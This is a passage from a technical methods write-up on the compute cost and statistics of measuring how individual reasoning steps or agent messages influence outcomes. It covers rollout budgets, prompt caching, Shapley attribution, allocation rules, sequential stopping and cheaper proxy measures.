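False positives also accumulate in studies of agents. Ten agents have 90 ordered pairs, so a network of influence based on uncorrected 5% tests would contain four or five false links on average, even if no agent influenced another. Testing each pair separately in five rounds of messages would produce more than 20. Comparisons between models have the same problem. None of the 78 pairwise differences between Canale and Soulis's diagnosers was statistically significant after correction.

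There are far more groups to test than pairs. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, studies how groups of neurons in small neural networks influence other neurons. Testing every group against every other would take on the order of 3^N tests for N neurons, or 59,049 for 10 neurons. Bleher therefore starts with pairs and extends a group only if its smaller parts have passed the test, with a Bonferroni correction at each group size. The correction sometimes removed a link between two neurons, which also eliminated many of the larger groups. A study of agents could save tests in the same way, but it would miss two agents that have no effect separately but a large effect together.

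## How cost grows with trace length and number of agents

Testing every step in a trace takes a lot of compute, because each intervention point needs its own batch of rollouts. A longer trace has more intervention points, and the rollouts from most of them also take more steps to finish, so total compute grows much faster than trace length.

### Generating the rollouts

Suppose a trace has M steps and L tokens, and a researcher runs R rollouts from each intervention point. If a rollout is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, rollouts from the start have about L tokens and rollouts near the end have almost none. The average is L/2, so the total number of generated tokens is about

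R × M × L/2

Bogdan and colleagues' design uses 100 rollouts per sentence on 20 traces, which average 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. This requires generating about 30 million tokens per trace and 600 million in total, while the traces themselves contain only about 84,000. The true total is probably 10% to 15% higher, because traces with more sentences usually have more tokens too, and multiplying the two averages ignores this. If neighbouring sentences didn't share batches of rollouts, the total would double.

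A trace ten times as long has ten times as many sentences, and its rollouts are ten times as long on average. Testing every sentence would take a hundred times as many tokens, or about 3 billion for a single trace. A Bonferroni correction for the extra tests would add about another 27%. Testing a fixed number of sentences would take only ten times as many tokens.

### Reading the prefix

The model has to process the prefix before it can continue a trace. A prefix and its continuation add up to about one full trace, so over all intervention points the model processes as many prefix tokens as it generates new tokens, another 30 million per trace. Prefix tokens take less compute each, because the model can process the whole prefix at once but has to generate new tokens one by one.

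Prefix caching reduces this cost further. The provider stores the intermediate results of processing a text and reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same text. Cached input usually costs about a tenth of the standard input price, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of agents that fail to use caching properly. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, list prices from January 2026 in dollars per million tokens. The last two columns give the cost of reading as a share of the cost of generating the same number of tokens:

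| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Reading, no cache | Reading, all cached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 0.175 | 14.00 | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 | 20% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.25 | 10.00 | 25% | 12.5% |

At the GPT-5.2 price, generating 600 million tokens would cost about $8,400, and reading the prefixes would add about $1,050 without caching or $105 with it. Caching therefore saves relatively little for a single reasoning trace.

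Prompt caching also requires a minimum prompt length. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 cached only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, which excludes roughly the first quarter of an average *Thought Anchors* trace, but those short prefixes contain only about 6% of the tokens to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro required 4,096 tokens, nearly the length of the whole trace. One different token near the start, such as a timestamp in the system prompt, prevents reuse of all the text after it. Stored prefixes also expire after five minutes to 24 hours, so it makes sense to run all the rollouts from one intervention point together. Lumer and colleagues sent a warm-up request so that the prefix was stored before their measurements began.

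### Agents reread their history

Caching matters much more for agents because an agent typically sends its whole history back to the model after each tool call, so the model reads the early part of a run repeatedly.

Suppose a run has T rounds and each adds c tokens to the history. By round k, the history is about k × c tokens long. A study that resamples every round will rerun round k in k different batches, once for each starting point up to and including round k. The tokens to read therefore add up to

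R × c × (1² + 2² + … + T²) ≈ R × c × T³/3

The number of tokens generated still grows with the square of the number of rounds, but the number of tokens read grows with the cube. Doubling the number of rounds quadruples the tokens generated and multiplies the tokens read by eight.

For example, suppose a run has 50 rounds that each add 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 200. With 100 rollouts per round, the model generates about 25 million tokens and reads about 4.2 billion. At Sonnet 4.5 prices, generation costs about $400 and reading costs about $12,500 without caching. Caching reduces the reading cost to about $1,700, including Anthropic's extra fee for storing new text, but this is still about four times the cost of generation.

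*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent results from running eight models on 500 software tasks. The agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as models in ordinary conversations about code. In a closer analysis of Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work, despite its low price per token.

Lumer and colleagues measured savings of 41% to 80% from caching in agents that answer research questions by searching the web. Those savings came mostly from a 10,000-token system prompt, and each session started from scratch. They recommend caching stable text like the system prompt and leaving out tool results, which other sessions are unlikely to reuse. In an influence study, however, every rollout in a batch shares the tool results from before the intervention point, so those results should be cached too.

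The cost of an agent study is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times with each model, and the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' own estimates don't help much, since they correlated only weakly with actual use and were nearly always too low. A few pilot rollouts from early, middle and late steps give a better estimate.

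All eight models used more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on tasks that every model solved. If failed rollouts also use more tokens than successful ones within a task, a limit on tokens per rollout will cut off more failures than successes. Dropping the rollouts that hit the limit would then inflate the success rate in both arms and could bias the difference between them. These rollouts, like malformed answers, should count as a separate outcome.

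### More agents

In a run with several agents, the natural unit of cost is the activation. Suppose the run has J activations. Resampling the first one means running all J again, while resampling the last means running only one. The total for one rollout from each intervention point is

J + (J − 1) + … + 1 = J(J + 1)/2 ≈ J²/2

If A agents take T turns each, the number of activations J is A × T, so the compute required grows with the square of both the number of agents and the number of turns. Four agents taking ten turns each make 40 activations, and resampling each activation with 100 rollouts takes 82,000 new activations. With eight agents, it takes 324,000.

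Larger teams may also need more turns. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work alone and another component combines their results. In a decentralised team they debate with each other, and in a centralised team an orchestrator directs them. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and direct messages between agents. The last column squares the number of turns to show what resampling all of them would cost:

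| Team | Turns per run, relative to one agent | Cost of resampling every turn, relative to one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Decentralised | 3.6 | 13 |
| Centralised | 3.9 | 15 |
| Hybrid | 6.2 | 38 |

The figure for independent teams is too high if the researcher reuses the other agents' recorded work. Those agents never see the change, so only the affected agent's later turns and the final step that combines the agents' work need to run again.

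*What Should Agents Say?* (2026) points out that when agents communicate, one agent's output becomes part of another's input, and later agents have to process earlier messages again. If every agent reads everything, the number of tokens to read grows with the cube of the number of agents, J, so doubling J multiplies the tokens by eight. The paper's proposed system slows this growth by sharing only actions, results and the state of the task, and keeping each agent's deliberation private.

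The number of messages can rise quickly too. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams that write software, it rose from 6.1 per run with two agents to 71.3 with eight. Beyond eight agents, the teams sent fewer messages to individual colleagues and more to the whole team. This limits the number of messages sent, but every other agent still has to read each team-wide message. In a team of 16, 34 such messages add 510 messages to the other agents' contexts.

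### Tools and restoring the state

Tools use computing resources that token counts don't include. In the example with 50 rounds and 100 rollouts per round, the agent completes about 127,500 rounds in total. If it runs a one-minute test suite in every tenth round, the tests alone take over 200 hours of computing time.

Each rollout also needs the environment as it was at the intervention point. For a reasoning trace, cutting off the text there is enough. But an agent may have edited files, installed software or started programs, and deleting these actions from its history doesn't undo them. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) explains why files and running programs have to be restored together. If a researcher restores only the files, a program that is still running may hold in memory file contents that no longer exist on disk.

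Dong and colleagues timed several methods on software tasks. The last column applies their average times to 5,000 rollouts, one after another:

| Method | One restore | 5,000 restores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the files, restart the agent and repeat its earlier actions | 14.2 seconds | 20 hours |
| Restore a snapshot of the virtual machine (two systems) | 0.42 and 0.64 seconds | 35 and 54 minutes |
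| DeltaBox, which stores only what changed | 0.002 seconds | 9 seconds |

Repeating earlier actions takes more time as the run gets longer. Snapshots avoid this, and one snapshot can start any number of rollouts. An ordinary virtual machine snapshot is probably fast enough for most studies, because a rollout with many model calls takes far longer than half a second.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo effects on the outside world, such as an email the agent has already sent. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents to use graphical interfaces, restores files, browser memory and running programs, but warns that this doesn't guarantee identical behaviour when external services are involved. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones, which also prevents thousands of rollouts from issuing real refunds.

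### One rerun per change in CAIR

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks the agents in a workflow by their influence on its final output. The method runs the workflow once on a sample query. Then, for each time an agent acted, a language model rewrites that agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid response to its input, and the rest of the workflow runs again. The score combines the change in the final text, adjusted for the size of the rewrite, with the change in which agents acted and in what order. An agent that acts several times gets the highest of its scores.

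If the original run has J activations, the reruns take about J(J − 1)/2 more. Giloni and colleagues add another J, for a total of J(J + 1)/2 per query. Their longest case had 13 activations, so the formula gives 91. The analysis took 1,466 seconds, or about 16 seconds per activation. From this they estimate that 15 queries with 70 activations each would take about a week. The formula is slightly too low because the original run and the rewriting calls each add J. Counting both gives 104 for the longest case, which lowers the time per activation and reduces the estimate to a little over six days.

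CAIR limits compute by rerunning the workflow only once per rewrite. With 100 reruns per rewrite, a week of reruns would become almost two years, unless many ran in parallel. But with a single rerun, ordinary variation between runs also raises the scores, much as sampling noise raises estimates of KL divergence. Taking the highest score also favours agents that act often, since they have more chances to get a high one. A placebo rerun with the original output would show how large these errors are.

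The rewrites are deliberately extreme, so the real effects should be large compared with the noise. CAIR's top-ranked agent matched that of a reference method based on 150 queries per function in 76% of cases, compared with 16% for random rankings. The complete rankings matched in only 29% of cases. Rankings this rough are useful for their intended purpose, choosing which agents most need safety filters, but not for claims about how much influence a particular agent had.

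### When a failure needs two mistakes

So far, each estimate has concerned one step at a time. This can mislead when a failure requires several steps to go wrong together. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer only if it copies the wrong order number and then also skips the check that would have caught the mistake. Each mistake happens 30% of the time, independently of the other, and in the recorded run both happened. The failure rate depends on which steps stay as recorded:

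| Steps kept as recorded | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 9% |
| Copying only | 30% |
| Checking only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

The two recorded mistakes, one in copying and a later one in checking, together raised the failure rate by 91 points. Resampling one step while keeping the other as recorded gives each step an effect of 70 points, for a total of 140. Resampling the other step in both arms gives each an effect of only 21 points, for a total of 42. The usual comparison, which uses a fresh original arm and resamples everything after the step, gives 21 points for copying and 70 for checking. These add up to 91, but checking gets most of the credit only because it comes later, even though the failure needed both mistakes equally.

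The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by averaging over all possible orders. If copying comes first, it adds 21 points and checking adds 70. If checking comes first, the numbers are reversed. Each step therefore gets 45.5 points. For n steps, the Shapley value of step i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of steps that doesn't include step i. Such a set is called a coalition, and |S| is the number of steps in it. Its value v(S) is the failure rate when the steps in S stay as recorded and the agent resamples all the others. The fraction is the share of orderings of the steps in which exactly the steps in S come before step i. The Shapley values of all the steps add up to the total effect.

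Shah tested the estimator in *Causal Agent Replay* on a simulated three-step run where the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both fail. The correct total was 0.91, as in the refund example, so each of those two steps should get 0.455. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for the third step. The nearly equal split is more convincing than the estimated total of 0.909, which is weak evidence for the method. Within each order, the contributions add up to the difference between keeping every step and keeping none, so the total can be right even if the split is wrong.

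Besides taking compute, Shapley values require runs in which a later step stays as recorded even though an earlier one has changed. In a real agent this can produce nonsense, such as a reply to a question that nobody asked. The failure rate in such runs may be a poor guide to how the agent normally behaves.

### The cost of Shapley values

Each coalition needs its own rollouts, and n steps have 2ⁿ coalitions because each step is either in a coalition or not. Three steps have 8 coalitions, 20 steps have about a million, and the 144 sentences of an average *Thought Anchors* trace have about 2 × 10⁴³.

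When a fixed share of the coalitions is sampled, the number to evaluate still doubles with each added tool or agent. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which measures how much each tool contributes to an agent's answers, samples half of the coalitions, reducing the number for eight tools from 256 to about 130. With 20 tools, half would be over 500,000.

Sampling random orders of the steps works much better. The researcher starts with all steps resampled, then fixes them at their original values one at a time in a random order, estimating the failure rate after each one. The change in the failure rate when a step is fixed is that step's contribution, and its average over many random orders is an unbiased estimate of the step's Shapley value.

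With P orders and K rollouts per coalition, this takes about P × K × n rollouts. On average, half of the steps in a rollout are fixed and need no model call. For a run with J activations, the total is therefore about

P × K × J²/2

Testing each activation separately in a trace of J activations, with R rollouts per intervention point, takes R × J²/2 activations. Sampling P orders with K rollouts per coalition takes about the same number when P × K equals R. For example, 100 orders with one rollout per coalition take about as many activations as 100 rollouts per intervention point. The precision is also similar, with a standard error of at least 7 percentage points when the failure rates are near 0.5. A step's contribution varies from one order to another, so for the same number of rollouts, sampling more orders is better than running more rollouts per coalition.

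The difference in compute is larger than the difference in the number of activations, because most coalitions leave out at least one early step. Their rollouts therefore have to start near the beginning of the run, and they soon diverge, so they share little text that a cache could reuse.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes Shapley values for training teams of agents, suggests that a few hundred orders are enough for a stable ranking. With 300 orders and one rollout per coalition, the standard error is still at least about 4 percentage points when failure rates are near 0.5. That is small enough to distinguish agents whose contributions differ by 20 points, but not agents whose contributions differ by 5.

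Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how quickly the estimates converge. They simulated economies and financial markets with four agents and five time steps, which makes 20 actions, and compared sampled Shapley values with exact ones. The range covers five language models and two simulations:

| Orders sampled | Average cosine similarity to the exact values |
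| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

Tang and colleagues use 1,000 orders, or about 20,000 simulations per event. This is feasible because they replace each missing action with a fixed safe one, such as holding all investments, instead of sampling a new one. Every action is then known in advance, so the simulations shouldn't need any new decisions from a language model. Their values therefore measure the difference from safe behaviour, not from what the agent might otherwise have done. Resampling the missing actions with a model would add sampling error to each coalition's value and slow convergence. Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 can leave errors of about 14% relative to the overall size of the values.

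Training is harder still, because the estimates have to be updated as the model changes. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider resampling each step during training computationally prohibitive. Instead, they group similar steps from existing rollouts and average how much hiding each step changes the probability of the next one. They call this Shapley-inspired, but it involves no coalitions and doesn't measure the effect on the final outcome.

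### Why Shah doesn't cache coalition values

The same coalition can come up in several random orders. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing each coalition's value to avoid estimating it again. This works well when repeating the calculation would give the same number, but repeating a rollout-based estimate gives a new estimate with new sampling error.

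Shah runs new rollouts each time a coalition's value is needed instead of storing the values. The confidence intervals are based on how much a step's contribution varies between orders. Three steps have only eight coalitions, so if the values were stored, a few hundred orders would reuse the same eight noisy estimates. The intervals would keep shrinking as the number of orders grew, even though the errors in those estimates stayed the same.

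Shah also pairs each order with its reverse. In the refund example, a pair covers both possible orders, so the choice of order adds no noise. The tool has a spending limit, but it doesn't stop partway through an order once further steps seem to make little difference. That common shortcut could miss a decisive late step.

With only a few steps, a researcher doesn't need to sample orders. For three steps, they can run 100 rollouts for each of the eight coalitions, put the failure rates into the formula, and calculate the standard error from the sampling error of each rate. Storing the values is harmless in this case because the standard error already accounts for their noise. With many steps, storing them would save little compute, since two random orders rarely produce the same coalition except near the beginning and the end.

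## Spending a fixed budget

Few studies have enough compute to test every step with as many rollouts as the sample-size formula requires. A researcher with a fixed budget can test blocks of steps before single steps, move rollouts to the points where they reduce the error most, or stop once the answer is clear. Measurements that need less compute can also replace some of the rollouts, if they agree with rollouts well enough.

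### Testing blocks before steps

Suppose a trace has 144 sentences, and a researcher runs rollouts only at every twelfth one. This takes 12 batches instead of 144, and the difference between two neighbouring batches is the net effect of the twelve sentences between them. If three blocks show a shift, testing every sentence inside them takes another 33 batches, for a total of 45. A full test would include all of these batches, so the screen adds none even if every block needs splitting.

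*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an automatic version called Pivotal Token Search, which Phi-4's developers used to make training data. The search estimates the success rate at both ends of a sequence and splits the sequence if the rates differ by more than a threshold. It repeats this on each part until the difference is below the threshold or only one token is left. For a 144-step trace with one jump, repeated halving needs at most nine batches.

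According to the report, the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the success rate moves almost entirely in one direction. Suppose that in the base-16 example, the chance of a correct answer fell from 50% to 20% over sentences 6 to 12 and returned to 50% at sentence 13. A block containing all eight sentences would show no net effect, so the search would never test the sentences inside it.

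Sampling error can also make the search miss a real jump. If the threshold is 20 points, a true jump of 20 points passes each comparison only about half the time, and the search loses the jump the first time a comparison fails. The threshold should be well below the smallest effect of interest. The search also tends to keep segments whose measured differences were large partly by chance, so the final estimates need fresh rollouts.

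Screening makes sense because only a few steps in a trace can have large effects. The success rate from a prefix is the average of the rates after all the steps the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. The changes along a trace are therefore zero on average and uncorrelated with each other, and by the end the rate is 0 or 1. If it starts at p₀, the squared changes must add up, on average, to

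p₀(1 − p₀) ≤ 0.25

An effect of 20 points contributes 0.04 to this sum, so a trace contains at most about six such steps on average, however long it is. This limit applies to effects measured without a semantic filter, in traces that the researcher didn't select by outcome.

Because the changes are uncorrelated, two large effects in the same block will cancel roughly as often as they reinforce each other. If three influential sentences are scattered at random over 12 blocks of 12 sentences, the chance that at least two share a block is 22%. The risk is higher when a model corrects a mistake straight away, because two adjacent sentences fall in the same block 92% of the time with blocks of 12 and 75% with blocks of four. Splitting a few randomly chosen blocks that showed no shift gives some idea of how much the screen misses.

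The model's own probabilities can serve as an even cheaper screen. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* first selects tokens where the model was uncertain, then tests only those with rollouts. For unfiltered effects there is a good reason to do this. Let π be the probability of the recorded step, and let q₁ and q₂ be the success rates after the recorded step and after the alternatives. The rate from the prefix is πq₁ + (1 − π)q₂, so the effect is

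q₁ − [πq₁ + (1 − π)q₂] = (1 − π)(q₁ − q₂)

A token with a probability of 95% therefore can't have an effect of more than 5 points. The bound is less useful for sentences, because a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 97%, has a probability of only 54%. It also doesn't apply to filtered effects, which can be large even for a step that the model was almost certain to write.

### Where the next rollout helps most

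Suppose point i has an outcome with standard deviation σᵢ, and each rollout from it costs cᵢ. With nᵢ rollouts, the variance of the estimated rate is σᵢ²/nᵢ, and one more rollout reduces it by about σᵢ²/nᵢ². The reduction per unit of cost is σᵢ²/(nᵢ²cᵢ). If this is higher at one point than at another, moving some of the budget there lowers the total variance. At the best allocation it is equal everywhere, which means that

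nᵢ ∝ σᵢ/√cᵢ

For a success rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). Neighbouring steps share batches, but this hardly changes the rule because nearly every batch is used in exactly two estimates.

The gains can be smaller than expected from the formula. In a run of 30 messages, a rollout from the first message takes 30 activations and a rollout from the last takes one. With equal standard deviations, the last point should get 5.5 times as many rollouts as the first, but the total variance is only 10% lower than with equal numbers of rollouts. If the success rate is 50% at the first ten points and 99% at the other twenty, the variance is 22% lower. Here the points with the most uncertain outcomes also need the longest rollouts, so the rule raises their share of rollouts for their higher standard deviation and lowers it for their greater compute.

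The same rule applies to the two arms of a single comparison. Suppose only a fifth of replacements are valid, and the researcher checks validity only after running each rollout to the end. Each valid replacement rollout then takes five times as much compute as an original one, so the original arm should have √5, or about 2.2, times as many valid rollouts. With a budget of 600 rollouts and rates near 0.5, this lowers the standard error of the effect from 7.1 points with equal arms to 6.6. Checking each replacement before continuing from it saves far more compute than this reallocation.

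Since σᵢ is unknown, it has to come from a pilot. Ten pilot rollouts that all fail give an estimated standard deviation of zero, and the rule would then assign no more rollouts to that point. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CERO*, avoid this when they allocate rollouts for training a model. They keep a running count of successes a and failures b for each prompt, both starting from a small positive number, and predict the variance as

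ab/[(a + b)(a + b + 1)]

If the success and failure counts both start at 1, the predicted standard deviation is 0.27 after ten failures and no successes, and 0.48 after five of each. The point with no successes therefore still gets more than half as many rollouts as the other. Zong and colleagues can also give old results less weight because the model changes during training. An influence study on a fixed model doesn't need this discounting.

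### The allocation theorem for counterfactual evaluations

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove a more general version of the rule. They study systems in which several agents each write an answer, a router picks one, and only that answer earns a reward. Each agent's contribution can be estimated with little compute, but the estimate may be wrong. An exact evaluation takes more compute because it reruns the system under the counterfactual, for instance with the agent removed.

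Their method evaluates contribution i with probability pᵢ. If it does, it adds the difference between the exact result and the cheap estimate, divided by pᵢ. Otherwise it keeps the cheap estimate. The division makes up for the evaluations that didn't happen, so the result is unbiased even if the cheap estimate is poor. The best probabilities under a fixed budget are

pᵢ = min{ 1, λ aᵢ √(σᵢ² + ηᵢ²) / √cᵢ }

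Here ηᵢ is the error of the low-compute estimate, σᵢ² is the variance of the exact evaluation, and aᵢ is the weight of this contribution in the training update. The constant λ makes the expected compute match the budget. Ben-Gal and Tong trace the square-root rule to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work on survey sampling. An influence study could use the same correction by computing a low-compute score for every step and running rollouts for a random selection of steps.

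The theorem assumes that the errors are known, so Ben-Gal and Tong also tested a version that estimates them. They used 18,432 sets of answers to grade-school maths problems, with one answer per set from each of three small Llama agents. They had already graded every answer, so they could simulate any allocation. The method used a fifth of the budget on a uniform pilot, learned to predict the size of the errors, and allocated the rest by the rule.

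With enough budget to evaluate a quarter of the sets, the two-stage method left 24% as much squared error as uniform allocation (95% interval 18% to 32%). Knowing the true errors would have reduced this to 5%. The gain depended almost entirely on one warning sign that was visible without grading, the size of the correction that the low-compute estimator had applied to its own result. Without it, the pilot did no better than uniform allocation. With an uninformative predictor, the two-stage method was 19% worse than uniform allocation because the pilot had used part of the budget.

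The test is encouraging for studies that have a good warning sign, but it was easier than allocating rollouts. Grading an answer gave the same result every time, and every evaluation took the same amount of compute. The test therefore didn't show how the method performs when evaluations are noisy or take different amounts of compute, which are the main difficulties in an influence study.

### Stopping early

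Stopping as soon as the difference between the arms is significant makes false alarms more likely, because each look at the data is another chance for one. If a step has no effect and the researcher tests at the 5% level after each of several equal batches, the chance of at least one significant result is:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
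| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

If the true effect is zero and there is no limit on how often we check the estimate, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually. The estimate varies randomly around zero as rollouts come in, and at some check it will be far enough from zero to cross the significance threshold.

A sequential interval prevents this because it covers the true effect at every look simultaneously with 95% probability. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each new pair of rollouts, one from each arm, against a particular value of the true effect. If that value is correct, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval contains every value against which the gambler hasn't yet reached 20 dollars. For two arms of n rollouts each, one version extends on either side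 of the estimate by

(1/n) √[ (n/2 + r)(2 ln 20 + ln(1 + n/(2r))) ]

The constant r must be fixed in advance and determines where the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. A value of 6.25 suits about 100 rollouts per arm:

| Rollouts per arm | Ordinary 95% interval, rates near 0.5 | Sequential interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | ±28 points | ±46 points |
| 50 | ±20 points | ±31 points |
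| 100 | ±14 points | ±21 points |
| 200 | ±10 points | ±15 points |
| 400 | ±7 points | ±11 points |

A test that allows unlimited looks at the data will usually end within 25 rollouts per arm when the effect is 60 points, but would need more than 400 when it is 10 points. Such a test is therefore a poor choice when most effects are small.

Checking the results only a few planned times sacrifices much less statistical power. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it at each later check. With checks after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 rollouts per arm and rates near 0.5, the estimated effect must exceed about 72, 36, 24, 18 and 14 percentage points, respectively, to be significant. The last threshold is almost the same as for a single test, so checking early loses little power. With either method, a test that stops because the estimate is large will tend to overstate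 the effect. A study that tests many steps must still correct for the number of steps.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses a different kind of early stopping, which ends the search along a trace rather than the sampling at one position. The study runs 64 rollouts at each position to find tokens where the success rate drops sharply. If all 64 fail at each of 20 consecutive tokens, it treats the trace as beyond recovery and stops the search.

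This rule is a reasonable heuristic. If the success rate is the same at all 20 positions, 1,280 failures in a row put it below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. Since changes in the rate are zero on average, the chance that a trace with a rate of 0.23% ever returns to 20% is at most 0.23/20, or 1.2%. This bound holds because the study keeps the first trace the model produces, right or wrong. If a trace were chosen because it succeeded, its rate would have to recover, and the rule would skip the step that caused the recovery.

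### Cheaper substitutes for rollouts

**Attention suppression.** A language model's attention mechanism determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, left the recorded text unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. They compared these changes with resampling estimates of one sentence's effect on another. The rank correlation was positive in 19 of 20 traces and averaged 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.27. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34.

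A low correlation is partly expected. Suppression measures only a sentence's direct effect, while resampling also includes its effects through the sentences in between. Noise in the rollouts also lowers the correlation. If true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and the sampling error is 7 points, even a perfect substitute would have a correlation of only about 0.58 with the rollout estimates. Dividing 0.20 by 0.58 to correct for this noise gives 0.34, which is still weak.

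Suppression would be only slightly better than chance as a screen. If both scores follow bell curves, keeping the half of the sentence pairs with the highest suppression scores retains about 67% of the strongest 5% of effects, compared with 50% for a random half. Bogdan and colleagues also scored sentences by how much attention each receives from a few specialised parts of the model, called receiver heads. That score had a rank correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's resampled effects on later sentences. Neither figure concerns effects on the final answer.

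**AttriCoT.** *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that deletes one sentence at a time and runs the model on the rest of the recorded text without generating anything. It measures how much less likely each later sentence becomes and fits a linear model to the results. Processing an average *Thought Anchors* trace once for each of its 144 sentences takes about 600,000 tokens. At the GPT-5.2 prices listed earlier, this would cost about $1, compared with $420 for generating the rollouts.

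AttriCoT needs little compute because it keeps the later text fixed. For the same reason, it can show which earlier sentences support the recorded wording of a later one, but not whether the run would have ended differently without them. In the base-16 example, deleting the decision to convert to decimal leaves the conversion itself in place, so the answer 19 remains likely, even though the model might never have written the conversion without that decision.

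Wei and colleagues evaluated AttriCoT by removing the sentences it ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the recorded text fell. On grade-school maths problems, the drop was 3% to 19% larger than with the better of two versions of Bogdan and colleagues' suppression method. This test uses the same kind of quantity that AttriCoT is designed to estimate, so it isn't evidence that AttriCoT agrees with rollouts.

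**Trained forecasters.** In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) train a copy of a model to predict how removing part of the prompt would change the original model's answer. The forecaster reads the prompt, one reasoning trace and the answer. Its training labels come from ten runs on each full prompt and ten on each shortened version. The forecasters' predictions had a rank correlation with such labels of 0.72 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 0.65 for a small Qwen model. For the Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.52 and GPT-5.4 0.42 by reading the same traces.

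Forecasts with a correlation of 0.72 would work well as a screen. Under the same bell-curve assumption, keeping the half with the highest forecasts retains about 98% of the strongest 5% of effects. But these forecasts concern parts of the prompt, not steps in the trace. Leaving the trace out of the forecaster's input lowered the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the forecasts seem to depend mostly on the prompt and the answer. There is therefore little reason to assume the same approach would work for a sentence in the middle of the reasoning.

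Forecasters also need training data that resemble their eventual use. When Levy and colleagues tested one on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.65. Brief further training raised it to between 0.64 and 0.85, but that requires new labels, which take 110 runs for a prompt with ten removable parts.

All these substitutes, like the draft-model score in *FOCUS*, measure something related to a step's total effect but not the effect itself. They are most useful for deciding where to run rollouts. A researcher who uses one for this should also test a random sample of low-scoring steps to find out what the substitute missed.

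### Charging for the signal

A signal that guides the allocation also uses compute, and a comparison that omits this compute can make a wasteful method look efficient. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of including it. They studied methods that divide a limited number of tokens among maths problems, giving more to problems where further reasoning seems likely to help. Each action extends one problem's trace by 256 tokens. The score is the average accuracy over the course of spending the budget.

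One method decides which problem to extend by checking whether four parallel traces agree on the answer. It extends only one of these traces and uses the other three just to check agreement. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method scored 0.819 when the three extra traces didn't count toward the budget. When Chu and colleagues kept the order of actions the same but counted all four traces, the score fell to 0.672. In their main comparison, giving each problem a turn scored 0.813.

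Using a separate model to grade reasoning steps worked no better. With the compute for grading counted towards the budget, this method scored 25% to 48% below taking turns, depending on the model and on whether the researchers measured compute in tokens, arithmetic operations or time. A much simpler predictor that estimated only whether the current answer was wrong improved on taking turns by 1.6% to 1.8%. More elaborate predictors of whether further reasoning would help added little further improvement.

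An influence study should likewise count the compute used for the pilot, rejected replacements, judge calls, placebo runs and any training data for a forecaster. A forecaster may still be worthwhile if many later studies can use it, but the comparison should then include the number of studies that share that compute.

### A plan for three agents and 30 messages

Suppose three agents exchange 30 messages, ten each, and the run ends in failure. A researcher wants to know which messages made failure more or less likely. The run has 30 activations, so one rollout from each message takes 30 × 31/2 = 465 activations, and 100 rollouts from each take 46,500. With a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests and rates near 0.5, this full test detects an effect of 26 percentage points with 80% power.

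The staged plan divides the run into five blocks of six messages. Rollouts from the start of each block take 30, 24, 18, 12 and 6 activations, so one rollout from every block takes 90 in total. The pilot runs ten rollouts per block, for 900 activations. It can detect only shifts of around 60 points or more, but it shows whether the restart procedure works, how much compute rollouts actually use, and where in the run the outcome is still open.

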